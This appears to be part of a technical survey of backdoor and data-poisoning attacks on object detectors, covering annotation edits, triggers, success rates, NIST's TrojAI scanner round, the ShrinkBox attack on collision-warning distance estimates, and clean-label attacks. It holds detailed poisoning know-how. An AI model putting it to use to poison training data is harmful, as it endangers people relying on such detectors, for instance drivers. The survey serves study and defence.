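Gu and colleagues relabelled stop signs in 2017, but Chan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments with triggers on detectors in 2022, testing four ways of altering the annotations. Researchers still use much the same set of attacks. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests a defence against misclassification, disappearance and generation.

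The success rates below come from the papers that introduced each attack. *BadDet+* later re-examined several of them under stricter tests and found much lower rates for some.

### Four edits to the annotation list

Chan and colleagues used "person" as the target class in all their main experiments. Applied to the street photograph, with its one car and one pedestrian, their four attacks look like this:

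| Attack | Position of the trigger | Edit to the annotations | Rule for the detector to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | A random spot, such as empty road | Add a "person" box centred on the trigger | The trigger is a person |
| Regional misclassification | The corner of the car's box | Change "car" to "person" | An object with the trigger on it is a person |
| Global misclassification | The corner of the image | Change "car" to "person" | Every object in an image with the trigger is a person |
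| Disappearance | The corner of the pedestrian's box | Delete the pedestrian's box | A person with the trigger on them is background |

These edits affect different parts of a detector's training. In the first stage of Faster R-CNN, an invented box turns some background anchors into examples of objects, and a deleted box does the reverse. Relabelling a car doesn't change the first stage's training, because the car's box is still there and its anchors still count as "object". It only gives a wrong label to the second stage, which assigns the class.

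The attacks also differ in what the attacker must specify. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, a help page for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, requires a target class for generation and global misclassification, and a victim class (which it calls the source class) for disappearance. Regional misclassification takes both, although the user can leave the victim class unset to attack objects of every class. For regional misclassification and disappearance, the toolkit drops any box too small to hold the trigger, which makes the test cleaner but excludes distant objects.

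### How often the attacks worked

Chan and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, a one-stage detector. They used COCO and PASCAL VOC, an older collection of photographs with 20 classes. The trigger was a small chessboard pattern blended into the image at half strength. The last four columns give the attack success rate in per cent.

| Attack | Images poisoned | Trigger size in pixels | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
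|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 9 × 9 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 29 × 29 | 88.2 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 59.4 |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 49 × 49 | 61.5 | 47.4 | 75.7 | 48.5 |
| Disappearance | 20% | 29 × 29 | 67.3 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 57.4 |

Generation had the highest success rate in every column, even though it used the smallest trigger and the fewest poisoned images. The detector's average confidence in the invented people was above 0.95.

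This attack is easy because the detector only has to learn a simple, consistent rule. The invented box was always 30 pixels wide and 60 high, with the chessboard in the middle. Clean images contain no chessboards, so they never contradict this rule. In effect, the detector learns one more thing that a person can look like. *BadDet+* does not try to improve on generation attacks, on the grounds that the existing ones already perform well.

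In a disappearance attack, the detector has to ignore something it has learned to recognise. The clean images still contain thousands of annotated people, and a patch 29 pixels square has to outweigh the evidence of a head, arms and legs. Chan and colleagues similarly explain that learning that a trigger cancels an object's features is more complicated than learning the trigger's own features. When the attack worked, the detector's average confidence score for the people who vanished was below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger.

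The other three attacks are harder to rank because they used different trigger sizes and poisoning rates, and the disappearance models for VOC trained on a larger version of that dataset. Disappearance did worse than regional misclassification on VOC but better with Faster R-CNN on COCO. Chan and colleagues attribute the weaker regional results on COCO to its many small objects. They also expected the global attack to be harder than the regional one, because a trigger in the corner of the image may be far from the objects it has to change. They write that the global attack scored lower with the same model and dataset, but in their table both attacks scored 75.7 per cent with YOLOv3 on VOC.

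The disappearance results also confirm that mAP is a poor measure of failure on one class. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, the trigger cut the average precision for people from 56.8 to 11.2 per cent, but the mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9 to 36.1.

### Rare classes and moving triggers

People are the most common class in these datasets, so Chan and colleagues repeated the attacks on VOC with "sheep" as the target class to see whether that mattered. The attack that makes Faster R-CNN detect nonexistent objects succeeded about as often with sheep as with people (98.7 per cent), and both misclassification attacks still worked, at 85.2 and 69.4 per cent. But the success rate of the disappearance attack fell from 67.3 to 37.2 per cent.

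Disappearance is the only one of the four attacks that uses up real examples of the target class. An attacker can invent sheep by putting the trigger in any photograph, or turn people, cars and chairs into sheep, but hiding sheep requires photographs of sheep. The experiment had so few of these that the poisoning rate was 1 per cent instead of 20. Because both the class and the number of poisoned images changed, the experiment doesn't show how much each affected the result. Poisoning a larger share of the sheep would also leave fewer clean examples for training the detector to recognise sheep.

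The trigger's pattern and position mattered less. Pictures of a Poké Ball, a sun or a watermelon worked about as well as the chessboard. Placing the trigger at random also worked about as well, whether within the box or, for the global attack, anywhere in the image. Regional misclassification stayed at 88 per cent and disappearance at about 68 per cent, while global misclassification fell from 61.5 to 58.9 per cent.

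In that test, however, the trigger had also moved around during training. *DETOUR* repeats the global attack on DETR, relabelling every object as "person", but always places the trigger in the top left corner of the training images. At test time, a 50-pixel trigger in the same corner succeeded 87 per cent of the time. Triggers of 10 to 40 pixels averaged only about 4 per cent over 144 positions across the image, because the detector had learned to respond to a pattern in a particular place.

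### What survived fine-tuning

Chan and colleagues also took the models they had poisoned on COCO, fine-tuned them on clean VOC images and tested them on VOC.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, before and after | YOLOv3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 95.4% → 93.8% | 95.8% → 92.1% |
| Disappearance | 80.0% → 63.0% | 57.4% → 50.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8% → 18.1% | 59.4% → 17.6% |
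| Global misclassification | 47.4% → 13.9% | 48.5% → 14.5% |

The "before" figures come from COCO test images and the "after" figures from VOC, so the differences are only approximate. Fine-tuning barely affected the generation attack, somewhat weakened the disappearance attack, and mostly stopped both misclassification attacks from working.

The authors think this is because an invented person depends only on the trigger, which looks the same in both datasets. Relabelling depends on both the trigger and the object, and the same class name can cover different objects in each dataset. In VOC, "tv" includes computer monitors and laptops, while in COCO it means only televisions. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the model label only 5 per cent of "tv" objects as people, compared with 38 per cent of cars.

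This explains the gap between televisions and cars. It is less convincing as an explanation for the whole drop, because cars presumably look much alike in both datasets and most of them still kept their class. Another possible reason is that the disappearance attack involved only people, the most common class, while relabelling had to work on all the others. Fine-tuning a detector poisoned to hide sheep would help to separate the two explanations.

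### Making any object disappear

Luo and colleagues, who worked at about the same time, wanted a trigger that hides objects of any class. This avoids the problem with sheep, since every annotated object can serve as a poisoned example. The attacker picks some objects at random, puts a white patch covering 1 per cent of the box's area at the centre of each box, and sets the box's width and height to zero.

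They poisoned 5 per cent of the training data (counted in objects, according to *BadDet+*) and tested three detectors on COCO, two of which, Sparse R-CNN and TOOD, were newer than Faster R-CNN. The table gives the mAP in per cent on test images in which every object carried the patch.

| Detector | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 35.2 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 35.7 | 7.7 |
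| TOOD | 39.2 | 13.5 |

On clean images, the poisoned models scored at most one point lower than the unpoisoned ones. Three other patch designs worked about equally well on Faster R-CNN. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned that model on clean images, its mAP on images with the patch stayed below 15, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that the disappearance effect largely persists after fine-tuning. But a low mAP doesn't prove that the objects vanished, because duplicate or badly placed boxes lower it too.

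Luo and colleagues describe their method as removing boxes, but their formula sets a box's size to zero and leaves the entry in the list with its class and centre. A box without area has an IoU of 0 with every anchor. If an anchor is matched to it anyway, the width target is the logarithm of zero, which is not finite. Software that discards empty boxes would turn the attack into ordinary deletion. With other software, the detector might learn something unintended. *BadDet+* reports "phantom" boxes near the attacked objects, probably because of the zero sizes, and therefore also tests a version that deletes the entries.

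Whether an attacker deletes a box or shrinks it to zero width affects how easily someone could find the poison. Luo and colleagues argue that their attack would escape human inspection because annotators often miss objects, especially in crowded scenes. That holds for deleted boxes, but a short script could find every zero-width box in the annotation file.

### When boxes overlap

Objects in real photographs often overlap. Suppose the pedestrian's box overlaps the car's, and the attacker puts a trigger on the pedestrian and deletes the pedestrian's box. Part of the trigger may lie inside the car's box, which is still in the annotations. The same pattern then appears in one region where the detector is trained to report nothing and in another where it is trained to report a car.

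With a small patch, this happens only if the patch falls in the overlap. It becomes a serious problem when the trigger fills the whole box, as it does in the attack that Shin (2024), in *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, describes. There, a second neural network computes a faint change to the image, and a mask confines the change to the chosen box:

$$T(x) = x + \mu(o) \odot g(x), \qquad \|g(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

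Here $g(x)$ is the computed pattern, $\mu(o)$ is the mask, equal to 1 inside the box of object $o$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any pixel can change. The limit was 0.02 for Faster R-CNN and 0.01 for the YOLO models. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker controls training and trains the detector and the pattern generator together.

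Shin handles overlaps by poisoning every box in an overlapping group. The algorithm starts with one box, adds every box that overlaps it, and repeats this for each added box until it finds no more. If the pedestrian overlaps the car and the car overlaps a bicycle, all three get the trigger and disappear, even if the pedestrian and the bicycle are far apart. This removes the contradiction but makes the attack less precise. In a row of parked cars, a chain that starts at one end could reach the other, and the training data would contain few examples of a hidden object overlapping a visible one.

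If an attacker relabels every rectangle containing the trigger as "person", a detector could learn to add a "person" box around the rectangle while still detecting the original object. This would be the same kind of double detection that *BadDet+* found in Chan and colleagues' attack. To discourage it, Shin spreads the trigger over the whole image with a probability of 20 per cent and relabels every object in it, so that the trigger's outline no longer matches any box.

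On VOC, Shin's success rates were 98.3 to 99.9 per cent for disappearance, 95.0 to 96.5 for misclassification and 87.1 to 95.2 for generation. Chan and colleagues' results would suggest the reverse order. Shin's trigger covers the entire object, so it doesn't have to outweigh its surroundings as a small patch does. Generation is harder because the invented boxes vary in size, and the detector must predict each one's dimensions from a pattern that people can barely see. Inventing a box is therefore easiest when the trigger is a distinct object and the box size is fixed, conditions that may not hold for every generation attack.

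### Choosing the goal at test time

In all these attacks, the attacker chooses the goal before training. *AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) is a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the goal after training, using a different trigger for each one. The same detector can be made to hide all objects or only those of one class, misclassify every object, label one chosen class as another, or report extra objects.

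With $K$ classes, Lu and colleagues count the possible goals as

$$3 + K + (K-1)^2 = K^2 - K + 4,$$

where 3 stands for the goals that apply to all classes, $K$ for hiding a single class and $(K-1)^2$ for turning one class into another. That gives 384 goals for VOC and 6,324 for COCO. The last term is slightly too small, because $K$ classes form $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs, so the total for VOC should be 403. In either case, there are too many for a detector to memorise a separate trigger for each.

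Their solution treats relabelling as a deletion plus an invention. To turn people into buses, the attacker asks for "remove person" and "generate bus". One small network produces the removal pattern, another produces the generation pattern, and their sum is the trigger. The detector then has to learn only $K+1$ removal patterns and $K+1$ generation patterns (42 in total for VOC), and how they combine.

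Detectors examine parts of an image separately, so a single large pattern could stop working when a region contains only a piece of it. Lu and colleagues therefore tile the whole image with a repeated patch of 30 by 30 pixels. They also choose the training images in each batch carefully, because VOC contains 21 times as many people as buses, and people often appear next to chairs. An image that trains the detector to miss chairs may therefore also train it to detect people correctly, which counteracts the patterns for hiding people.

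The table gives their success rates in per cent.

| Goal | Faster R-CNN, VOC | DETR, VOC | YOLOv3, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | DETR, COCO | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all objects | 97.5 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 96.5 |
| Hide one class | 86.2 | 91.1 | 97.5 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| Misclassify all objects | 97.8 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 79.6 |
| Turn one class into another | 80.6 | 83.0 | 52.2 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 31.4 |
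| Report extra objects | 88.8 | 98.3 | 50.7 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 49.0 |

More specific goals were harder to achieve, particularly on COCO, which has 80 classes. Even so, *AnywhereDoor* turned one class into another on VOC 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with only 9.7 and 32.5 per cent for two older attacks on image classifiers that Lu and colleagues adapted to the same task. The detectors' mAP on clean images fell by between 1.2 and 3.2 points.

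Several of the high scores depend on generous definitions of success. An object counts as misclassified if the detector no longer reports its original class at that location, so a detector that reported nothing would score 100 per cent. Turning one class into another counts as a success even if the original detection remains alongside the new one. Adding an object counts as a success if the number of boxes goes up by one. The paper's main text also refers to hundreds of class combinations for relabelling, but according to the appendix the test used five classes (person, car, bus, bicycle and motorcycle), which form only 20 ordered pairs.

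Lu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding one class sometimes disturbs the others, especially when the hidden class is common, like people. Their attacker also can't choose the size or position of a box, or make a goal depend on the scene, for example by hiding only the person next to the car. The trigger covers the whole picture, so the attacker has to alter the digital image before it reaches the detector and can't use a physical object such as a sticker on a car.

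### Making the detector fail altogether

An attacker may not care which mistakes the detector makes. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two backdoors that make the whole output useless whenever the trigger is in view. The attacker controls the training and adds a loss term that rewards bad output on images with the trigger, without changing any annotations.

SPONGE fills the image with false detections. Its loss term pushes the detector to treat more of the background as objects and is meant to raise the confidence of the false boxes above the threshold. It also shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less, which prevents NMS from removing them. BLINDING suppresses detections by making every region look like background and spreading the class probabilities so thinly that no box reaches the confidence threshold.

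Zhang and colleagues compared BLINDING and SPONGE with Chan and colleagues' older attacks, using one trigger at a random position in each image. An unpoisoned Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 33.2 on COCO images with the trigger. The older attacks lowered this to 25.8 (regional misclassification), 17.0 (generation) and 14.4 (global misclassification). BLINDING lowered it to 6.6 and SPONGE to 0.4.

This comparison is of limited use for ranking attacks, because a regional attack that changed exactly one object in each picture would succeed and still leave most of the mAP intact. The figures do show how much more damage an attacker can do who controls the training but gives up control over the kind of mistake the model makes.

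SPONGE also slows the detector down, because NMS has to compare all the extra boxes with one another. Zhang and colleagues put the delay at roughly seven to ten times the normal processing time, averaged over a processor and two graphics cards, but the slow processor dominates that average. On the faster card, YOLOv5 went from 5.1 to 114.3 milliseconds per COCO image, about 22 times as long. An operator would probably notice a detector that slows down and covers the picture with boxes. BLINDING would be harder to spot, because a detector that finds nothing gives the same output as a working detector gives on an empty road.

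## Moving and resizing boxes while the class stays right

An attacker can leave the class "car" alone and still move the box by changing its centre, or resize it by changing its width or height. Either change causes errors in a program that uses the box to work out where the car is or how far away it is, but not in one that only checks whether a car is present.

### How large a change counts as a miss

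Shifting a box sideways by a third of its width, 40 pixels for the car, lowers the IoU to exactly 0.5, the usual threshold. A diagonal shift needs only about 18 per cent of the width and the same percentage of the height, which for the car means 22 pixels to the right and about 17 down.

For a change of size, suppose the attacker keeps the centre and multiplies both sides by $s$. If $s$ is greater than 1, the original box lies inside the new one, so the overlap is the original area:

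$$\text{IoU} = \frac{wh}{s^2\,wh} = \frac{1}{s^2}$$

This equals 0.5 when $s = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If $s$ is less than 1, the new box lies inside the original and the IoU is $s^2$, which equals 0.5 when $s$ is about 0.71. The table shows how far the attacker can change the car's 120 × 90 pixel box before it counts as a miss.

| IoU threshold | Sideways shift | Enlarged box | Shrunken box |
|---|---|---|---|
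| 0.5 | 40 pixels | 170 × 127 | 85 × 64 |
| 0.75 | 17 pixels | 139 × 104 | 104 × 78 |
| 0.95 | 3 pixels | 123 × 92 | 117 × 88 |

A shrunken box can also move anywhere inside the original without lowering IoU further. At a threshold of 0.5, a box of 85 × 64 pixels counts as correct whether it sits in the middle of the car or covers only the front bumper and one wheel.

Few researchers have attacked a box's position or size. None of the four attacks in *BadDet* moves or resizes a real object's box, and none of the goals that Lu and colleagues let the attacker choose at test time involves doing so. *DETOUR*'s table comparing published attacks has columns for misclassification, disappearance and generation, but not for position or size. Luo and colleagues used zero-size boxes to delete objects. A search found four pieces of work that do target position or size: an attack on distance estimation,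 a set of test models from the US government, *Phantom*, and a watermark meant to protect detectors from theft.

### Making a car look farther away

The clearest evidence of harm comes from driver assistance. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) attacks a collision-warning system that uses only a camera. A detector finds the cars, and a second, small network, DECADE, estimates the distance to each one from features of its box, such as height and width. Distant cars have small boxes, so DECADE overestimates the distance to a car whose box is too small.

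The attacker wants each car to appear 5 metres farther off than it is. Shahzad and colleagues approximate the distance $d$ from the box height $h$ as

$$d = \frac{k}{h} + c,$$

where $k$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. For each car to be poisoned, they estimate the distance from the annotated height, add 5 metres, and solve for the height that matches the new distance. They then reduce the width by the same percentage to keep the box's proportions.

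If $c$ is zero, this multiplies both sides of the box by $d/(d+5)$. If the car in the street photograph is 20 metres away, its box shrinks to 80 per cent of its width and height, or 96 × 72 pixels, and the IoU with the true box is 0.64. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the shrunken box counts as correct for any car more than about 12 metres away. A driver approaching a stationary car at 50 kilometres an hour would get about a third of a second less warning from an error of 5 metres.

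The experiments used KITTI, a collection of driving scenes annotated with boxes and distances, and six detectors from the YOLO family. The trigger was a Poké Ball patch in the middle of the car, 40 per cent of the height of the car's box. At a poisoning rate of 4 per cent, the attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the medium-sized YOLOv9. The poisoning rate is a share of the 14,800 cars suitable for poisoning, so the attacker altered only about 590 cars, or 1.7 per cent of all annotated objects. Larger models learned the rule from fewer examples. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time on the medium-sized YOLOv10 but only about 31 per cent of the time on the smallest.

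These success rates are somewhat generous. The calculation includes only predictions whose IoU with the shrunken box is at least 0.6, and it counts a prediction as a success if its height is closer to the shrunken height than to the true one. For cars nearer than about 17 metres (again with $c$ at zero), the true box and the shrunken box have an IoU below 0.6, so if the detector ignored the trigger and boxed such a car correctly, the calculation would exclude the prediction instead of counting it as a failure.

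The distance errors don't have this problem, because Shahzad and colleagues computed them over all 1,701 suitable cars in the test images. With unpoisoned detectors, the mean error was between 1.6 and 1.7 metres. With the trigger present, it was at least 5 metres wherever the success rate reached 95 per cent. The highest figure, 5.5 metres, came from a detector trained with half of the suitable cars poisoned.

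Shahzad and colleagues also argue that mAP doesn't reveal the attack, even on images with the trigger. But they compared the detector's boxes on those images with the shrunken annotations, which a successful attack will match. Their mAP averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the shrunken box for the car at 20 metres, which has an IoU of 0.64 with the true box, would pass only three of them. A tester who had both the trigger and correct annotations would therefore see the score fall. In practice testers don't have the trigger, so the attack is hidden from them as any other backdoor would be.

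The claim that the annotations would pass inspection is more convincing, because a box that is a fifth too small looks like careless work, whereas a missing box or a car labelled "person" is plainly wrong. The Poké Ball on the car would still reveal the attack to anyone who looked at the photograph.

### Moving a box by its own size

TrojAI was a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 and paid several teams to build scanners to find backdoors in finished models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the models and ran a competition in rounds. The first object-detection round, in the summer of 2022, used detectors trained on COCO. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the training set had 144 models, half of them with a backdoor.

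NIST's second object-detection round, *object-detection-feb2023*, introduced triggers that move boxes. It lists four types of trigger: misclassification, evasion (a box disappears), injection (a box appears around the trigger) and localisation. A localisation trigger moves a box up, down, left or right by the box's own size. The car's box would move 120 pixels sideways or 90 pixels up or down, so it would touch its old position along one edge and have an IoU of zero with it. The detector would miss the car at any IoU threshold and report another one right beside it.

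A trigger could be local, affecting only the object it was on, or global, affecting every object of the victim class. Some triggers worked only in a certain colour, shape, texture or position on the object. To make scanning harder, NIST added triggers in invalid configurations and put triggers into the data of clean models. It left the annotations unchanged in both cases.

The round used SSD (a one-stage detector), Faster R-CNN (two-stage) and DETR (a transformer). Some models were trained on street scenes with artificial traffic signs pasted in, and others on aerial photographs. NIST left DETR out of the aerial set because training was unstable. It planned 128 models for training the scanners, 192 for testing them and 192 to be held back. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report slightly fewer, with 121, 185 and 180.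 In one of their examples, an aerial photograph, the trigger sits on a roundabout, where it could pass for public art, and the detector puts the roundabout's box in the wrong place.

Reese and colleagues give no separate results for localisation triggers, but they did analyse which properties of a model made its backdoor harder to find. In the 2023 round, almost none of the trigger settings they examined changed the scanners' accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. This suggests that backdoors that moved boxes were about as easy to find as those with other effects, but the evidence is weak because the analysis had already dropped 108 of the 141 recorded properties as irrelevant or redundant.

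The 2022 round allows a rough comparison by trigger type. The scanners' accuracy was 66.7 per cent on models with a misclassification trigger and 89.1 per cent on all other models, including clean ones. Based on the counts in the same table, accuracy was roughly 93 per cent on models with some other kind of trigger and 87 per cent on clean models. Changing the class was therefore the hardest effect to detect, although the table doesn't show how many of the other triggers, if any, moved boxes.

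TrojAI evaluated the scanners, so its results don't show how reliably a localisation trigger moves a box. But NIST set accuracy criteria for the models it released, so the round at least suggests that object detectors can learn to respond to such a trigger and still work well otherwise.

### Phantom: two objects that overlap

*Phantom* (CVPR 2026) moves boxes by exploiting NMS. Its trigger is an everyday event, one object overlapping another, so the attacker doesn't need a patch or any change to the pixels. *CIS-BA* (2025) had already used interactions between objects as triggers, but only to make detectors misclassify or miss objects.

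Suppose the attacker wants a car to appear too far to the right whenever a van, the trigger object, overlaps it. In some training images, the attacker adds a second "car" box to the annotations, 30 pixels to the right of the true one. The detector learns to predict both. An extra loss term pushes the van's confidence score highest, the true box's next and the added box's lowest, for example 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70.

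When the car is alone, its true box and the added box have an IoU of 0.6. If the NMS limit is 0.5, NMS keeps the true box and removes the added one, so the output looks normal. Now a van stops partly in front of the car, and its box is the same size as the car's but 30 pixels to the left. The van's box has an IoU of 0.6 with the true box but only 0.33 with the added one. NMS keeps the van's box and removes the car's true box, so no remaining box overlaps the added one enough to remove it. The detector reports a van and a car, with the car 30 pixels too far right.

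The other variants differ in which boxes the attacker adds. The table also gives the range of success rates, in per cent, that *Phantom* reports for four detectors (YOLOv8, v9, v11 and v12).

| Goal | Boxes added around the victim | COCO | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | One, with the target class | 81.5–89.2 | 90.7–98.0 |
| Mislocalisation | One, with the victim class | 78.5–83.1 | 92.8–94.8 |
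| Disappearance | None | 81.5–87.7 | 94.8–96.9 |
| Generation | Two, one with each class | 78.5–89.2 | 92.8–95.6 |

Mislocalisation worked about as well as the other goals, but the COCO test was probably small. All 16 success rates behind the COCO column are multiples of 1/65, which suggests the test attacked 65 objects. The margin of error for a sample that size is around 9 percentage points either way, so the differences between the rows mean little.

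A high success rate also doesn't show that the box moved far. The added box has to overlap the true one by at least the NMS limit, or NMS would keep both. With a limit of 0.5, a sideways shift can be at most a third of the object's width, the same error that the standard test at an IoU of 0.5 allows. The shifted car in the example has an IoU of 0.6 with its true position and would still count as a correct detection. TrojAI's localisation triggers, which move a box by its full size, have a much larger effect.

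The explanation also assumes that NMS compares boxes of different classes. Many detectors apply NMS to each class separately, and in those the training would presumably have to lower the confidence of the true box itself whenever a van is in front of the car.

On COCO, mislocalisation lowered the average precision for the victim class by 10 to 12 points, which an owner might notice, although the mAP over all classes changed by at most 0.6 points. Generation, which also adds a second box with the victim class, lowered that class's average precision by 15 to 19 points, while misclassification and disappearance lowered it by about 2 at most. These figures probably come from test images without the trigger, since misclassification would otherwise have caused a large drop too. The larger drops are probably due to the detector sometimes predicting the extra box when no trigger is present.

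*Phantom* has no effect on DETR, which doesn't use NMS. This limits the attack but supports the explanation that it works through NMS. Softer versions of NMS, which lower the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, didn't stop the attack, although the paper describes those results only in words.

The paper also acknowledges that the attack is very sensitive to the size and location of the trigger object. The overlap condition may be one reason. The box of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high, right in front of the car, has an IoU of at most 0.32 with the car's box, too little for NMS to remove it at a threshold of 0.5. The outdoor demonstrations in the supplementary material show people whom the detector labels as pizza or misses, but no moved boxes.

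A dishonest annotator could not carry out *Phantom* alone, even though it changes no pixels. The confidence order comes from an added loss term, so the attacker has to control the training as well as the annotations.

### Enlarged boxes as a watermark

A company that offers a detector as an online service risks having it copied, because a customer can send in photographs, collect the boxes that come back, and train a new detector on them. The company can poison those boxes, and *Bounding-box Watermarking* (Koda and Morikawa, 2024) used this to mark stolen models. It appeared eight months before *ShrinkBox*, which describes itself as the first backdoor attack on box size. That description is true only if defensive uses are excluded.

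The company can't use a patch as the trigger, because the thief has the original photographs. Koda and Morikawa instead used a group of similar-looking objects. They cut the annotated objects out of the training images, used a separate network to describe each one numerically, and picked the most compact cluster of the size they wanted. In one VOC experiment, this cluster seemed to consist of small cars. When the service detects an object in the cluster, it keeps the class and the centre but multiplies the width and height by $\delta$. With $\delta = 1.05$, a box of 120 × 90 pixels grows to 126 × 94.5 and has an IoU of about 0.91 with the original.

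To test a suspicious model $g$, the company compares its boxes with those of the original model $f$:

$$S = \frac{\text{mean of } \dfrac{w_g h_g}{w_f h_f} \text{ over objects in the cluster}}{\text{mean of } \dfrac{w_g h_g}{w_f h_f} \text{ over all other objects}}$$

A copy that has fully learned the 5 per cent enlargement scores about 1.10, and an independently trained model should score about 1. The score is divided by the result for the other objects because a model that drew every box slightly too large would otherwise look like a copy.

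Koda and Morikawa trained 30 copies and 30 independent models for each setting. They measured how often a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, where 50 per cent is chance. On VOC, enlarging the boxes of 2 per cent of objects by 5 per cent gave a result of 100 per cent. With 1 per cent of objects, the result was 43 per cent, and a 20 per cent enlargement raised it only to 67 per cent.

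CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrian images from city streets, was harder. The best setting scored 99.9, but it altered more objects and enlarged their boxes by 20 per cent. Most of that score did not come from the poisoned boxes, because copies without a watermark already scored 87. They happened to draw larger boxes around the objects in the cluster.

The choice of objects seems to matter as much as their number. In another experiment, the thief used COCO photographs to copy a model trained on VOC. When the service altered 0.60 per cent of the boxes, the test scored 4, far worse than chance. When it altered a different cluster, covering 0.63 per cent of the boxes, the test scored 100.

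The watermark survived pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) and fine-tuning on clean data, unless the thief did so much of either that the copy stopped working well. It also carried over to a Faster R-CNN copy on two of the three datasets. The exception was CityPersons, where the copy detected objects too poorly to be worth stealing. Correcting the boxes before training weakened the watermark more. When Koda and Morikawa assumed a thief who could find and correct 80 per cent of the altered boxes, the score on VOC fell from 100 to 72 for a 5 per cent enlargement and to 95 for a 20 per cent one. On a dataset of traffic signs, even the 20 per cent enlargement scored only 62.

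Honest customers also receive the altered boxes, because the service can't tell them from thieves. Koda and Morikawa prefer enlarging boxes to shrinking or shifting them because the object then stays inside its box. Enlarging is also safer for customers who estimate distances, because it makes objects seem closer than they are. By Shahzad and colleagues' formula with $c$ at zero, a car 20 metres away seems to be about 19 metres away if its box is 5 per cent too tall, and about 21 metres away if its box is 5 per cent too short.

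## Altering only the images or only the annotations

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker puts a trigger into the photograph and edits the boxes to match. Anyone who compares the photograph with its boxes can see that something is wrong, and Shahzad and colleagues expect automated checks to detect it too. Many attackers also can't change both. A hired annotator usually controls only the annotations, and someone who plants pictures on the web controls only the photographs.

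In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images, and the annotations stay correct. An annotation-only attack changes only the boxes or classes assigned to genuine photographs.

### Triggers that agree with the boxes

The attacker in the work of Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, can change some of the training images and knows nothing else about the training. To make objects disappear, the attacker scatters five small patches of random noise over parts of a photograph that lie outside every box. The annotations are still right, because no object has come or gone. But the detector now sees thousands of patches in places where the correct answer is "nothing here". In the YOLO family, the part of the loss that does the damage is

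$$L_{\text{noobj}} = \lambda \sum_{a \,\in\, \text{background}} (C_a - 0)^2,$$

where $C_a$ is the detector's confidence that candidate box $a$ holds an object. The target is 0 for every candidate that matches no annotated object, so training pushes the confidence down wherever a patch lies. If somebody later sticks the patch on a car, the detector gets the features of a car together with a pattern it has only met in the background. When the pattern outweighs the car, the car vanishes. The patch isn't tied to a class, so it can hide a pedestrian or a bus as well.

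To make the detector report objects that don't exist, the attacker puts the patch in the middle of every annotated object of the target class. The boxes are correct again, but the detector learns to associate the patch with that class, and it then produces a box when the patch appears on empty road. For the target class, Cheng and colleagues chose hair dryers, which appear in only 0.16 per cent of COCO's training images, or about 190.

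| Detector | Images poisoned for disappearance | Disappearance success | Generation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |

Unpoisoned detectors missed at most 6.6 per cent of the objects with a patch on them, and poisoning lowered mAP on clean images by at most 0.9 points.

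The paper's main result, a success rate above 92 per cent at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, applies only to disappearance on YOLOv3. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the success rate was 43.9 per cent. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, Cheng and colleagues altered every training image, which few attackers could do, and DETR still found about half of the objects. Differences in how the detectors treat background may explain the gap. Faster R-CNN trains on a more even mix of object and background regions than YOLO does, and DETR gives its "no object" entries a tenth of the normal weight, so background examples have less influence on training in both.

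The test also required objects to be at least five times as wide and as high as the patch, which ensures that the patch isn't simply covering them. With the standard 30-pixel patch, this excludes any object less than 150 pixels wide or high, including the car in the street photograph. *BadDet+* describes the practical effect of this and other early attacks as limited.

The hair dryer results also have a gap. Every hair dryer in the training data had a patch on it, so the detector never saw one without it and may have become worse at detecting plain hair dryers. That would barely change the overall mAP.

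After fine-tuning on 21,000 clean images, the generation attack still worked nearly every time and the disappearance attack more than 90 per cent of the time.

Unlike those two attacks, the one in *Mirage* (2026) is meant to make a detector misclassify an existing object. It targets detectors that use LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The attacker attaches a patch to chosen objects in the training scans without changing their classes or boxes. The trained detector should then misclassify objects with the patch.

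### A photograph that changes when it shrinks

Cheng and colleagues' patches are visible to anyone who opens the image, whereas *TransCAB* (2022), originally called MACAB, hides the trigger from anyone checking the data. It came out ten months before *Attacking by Aligning*, though each paper describes its attack as the first of its kind on detectors.

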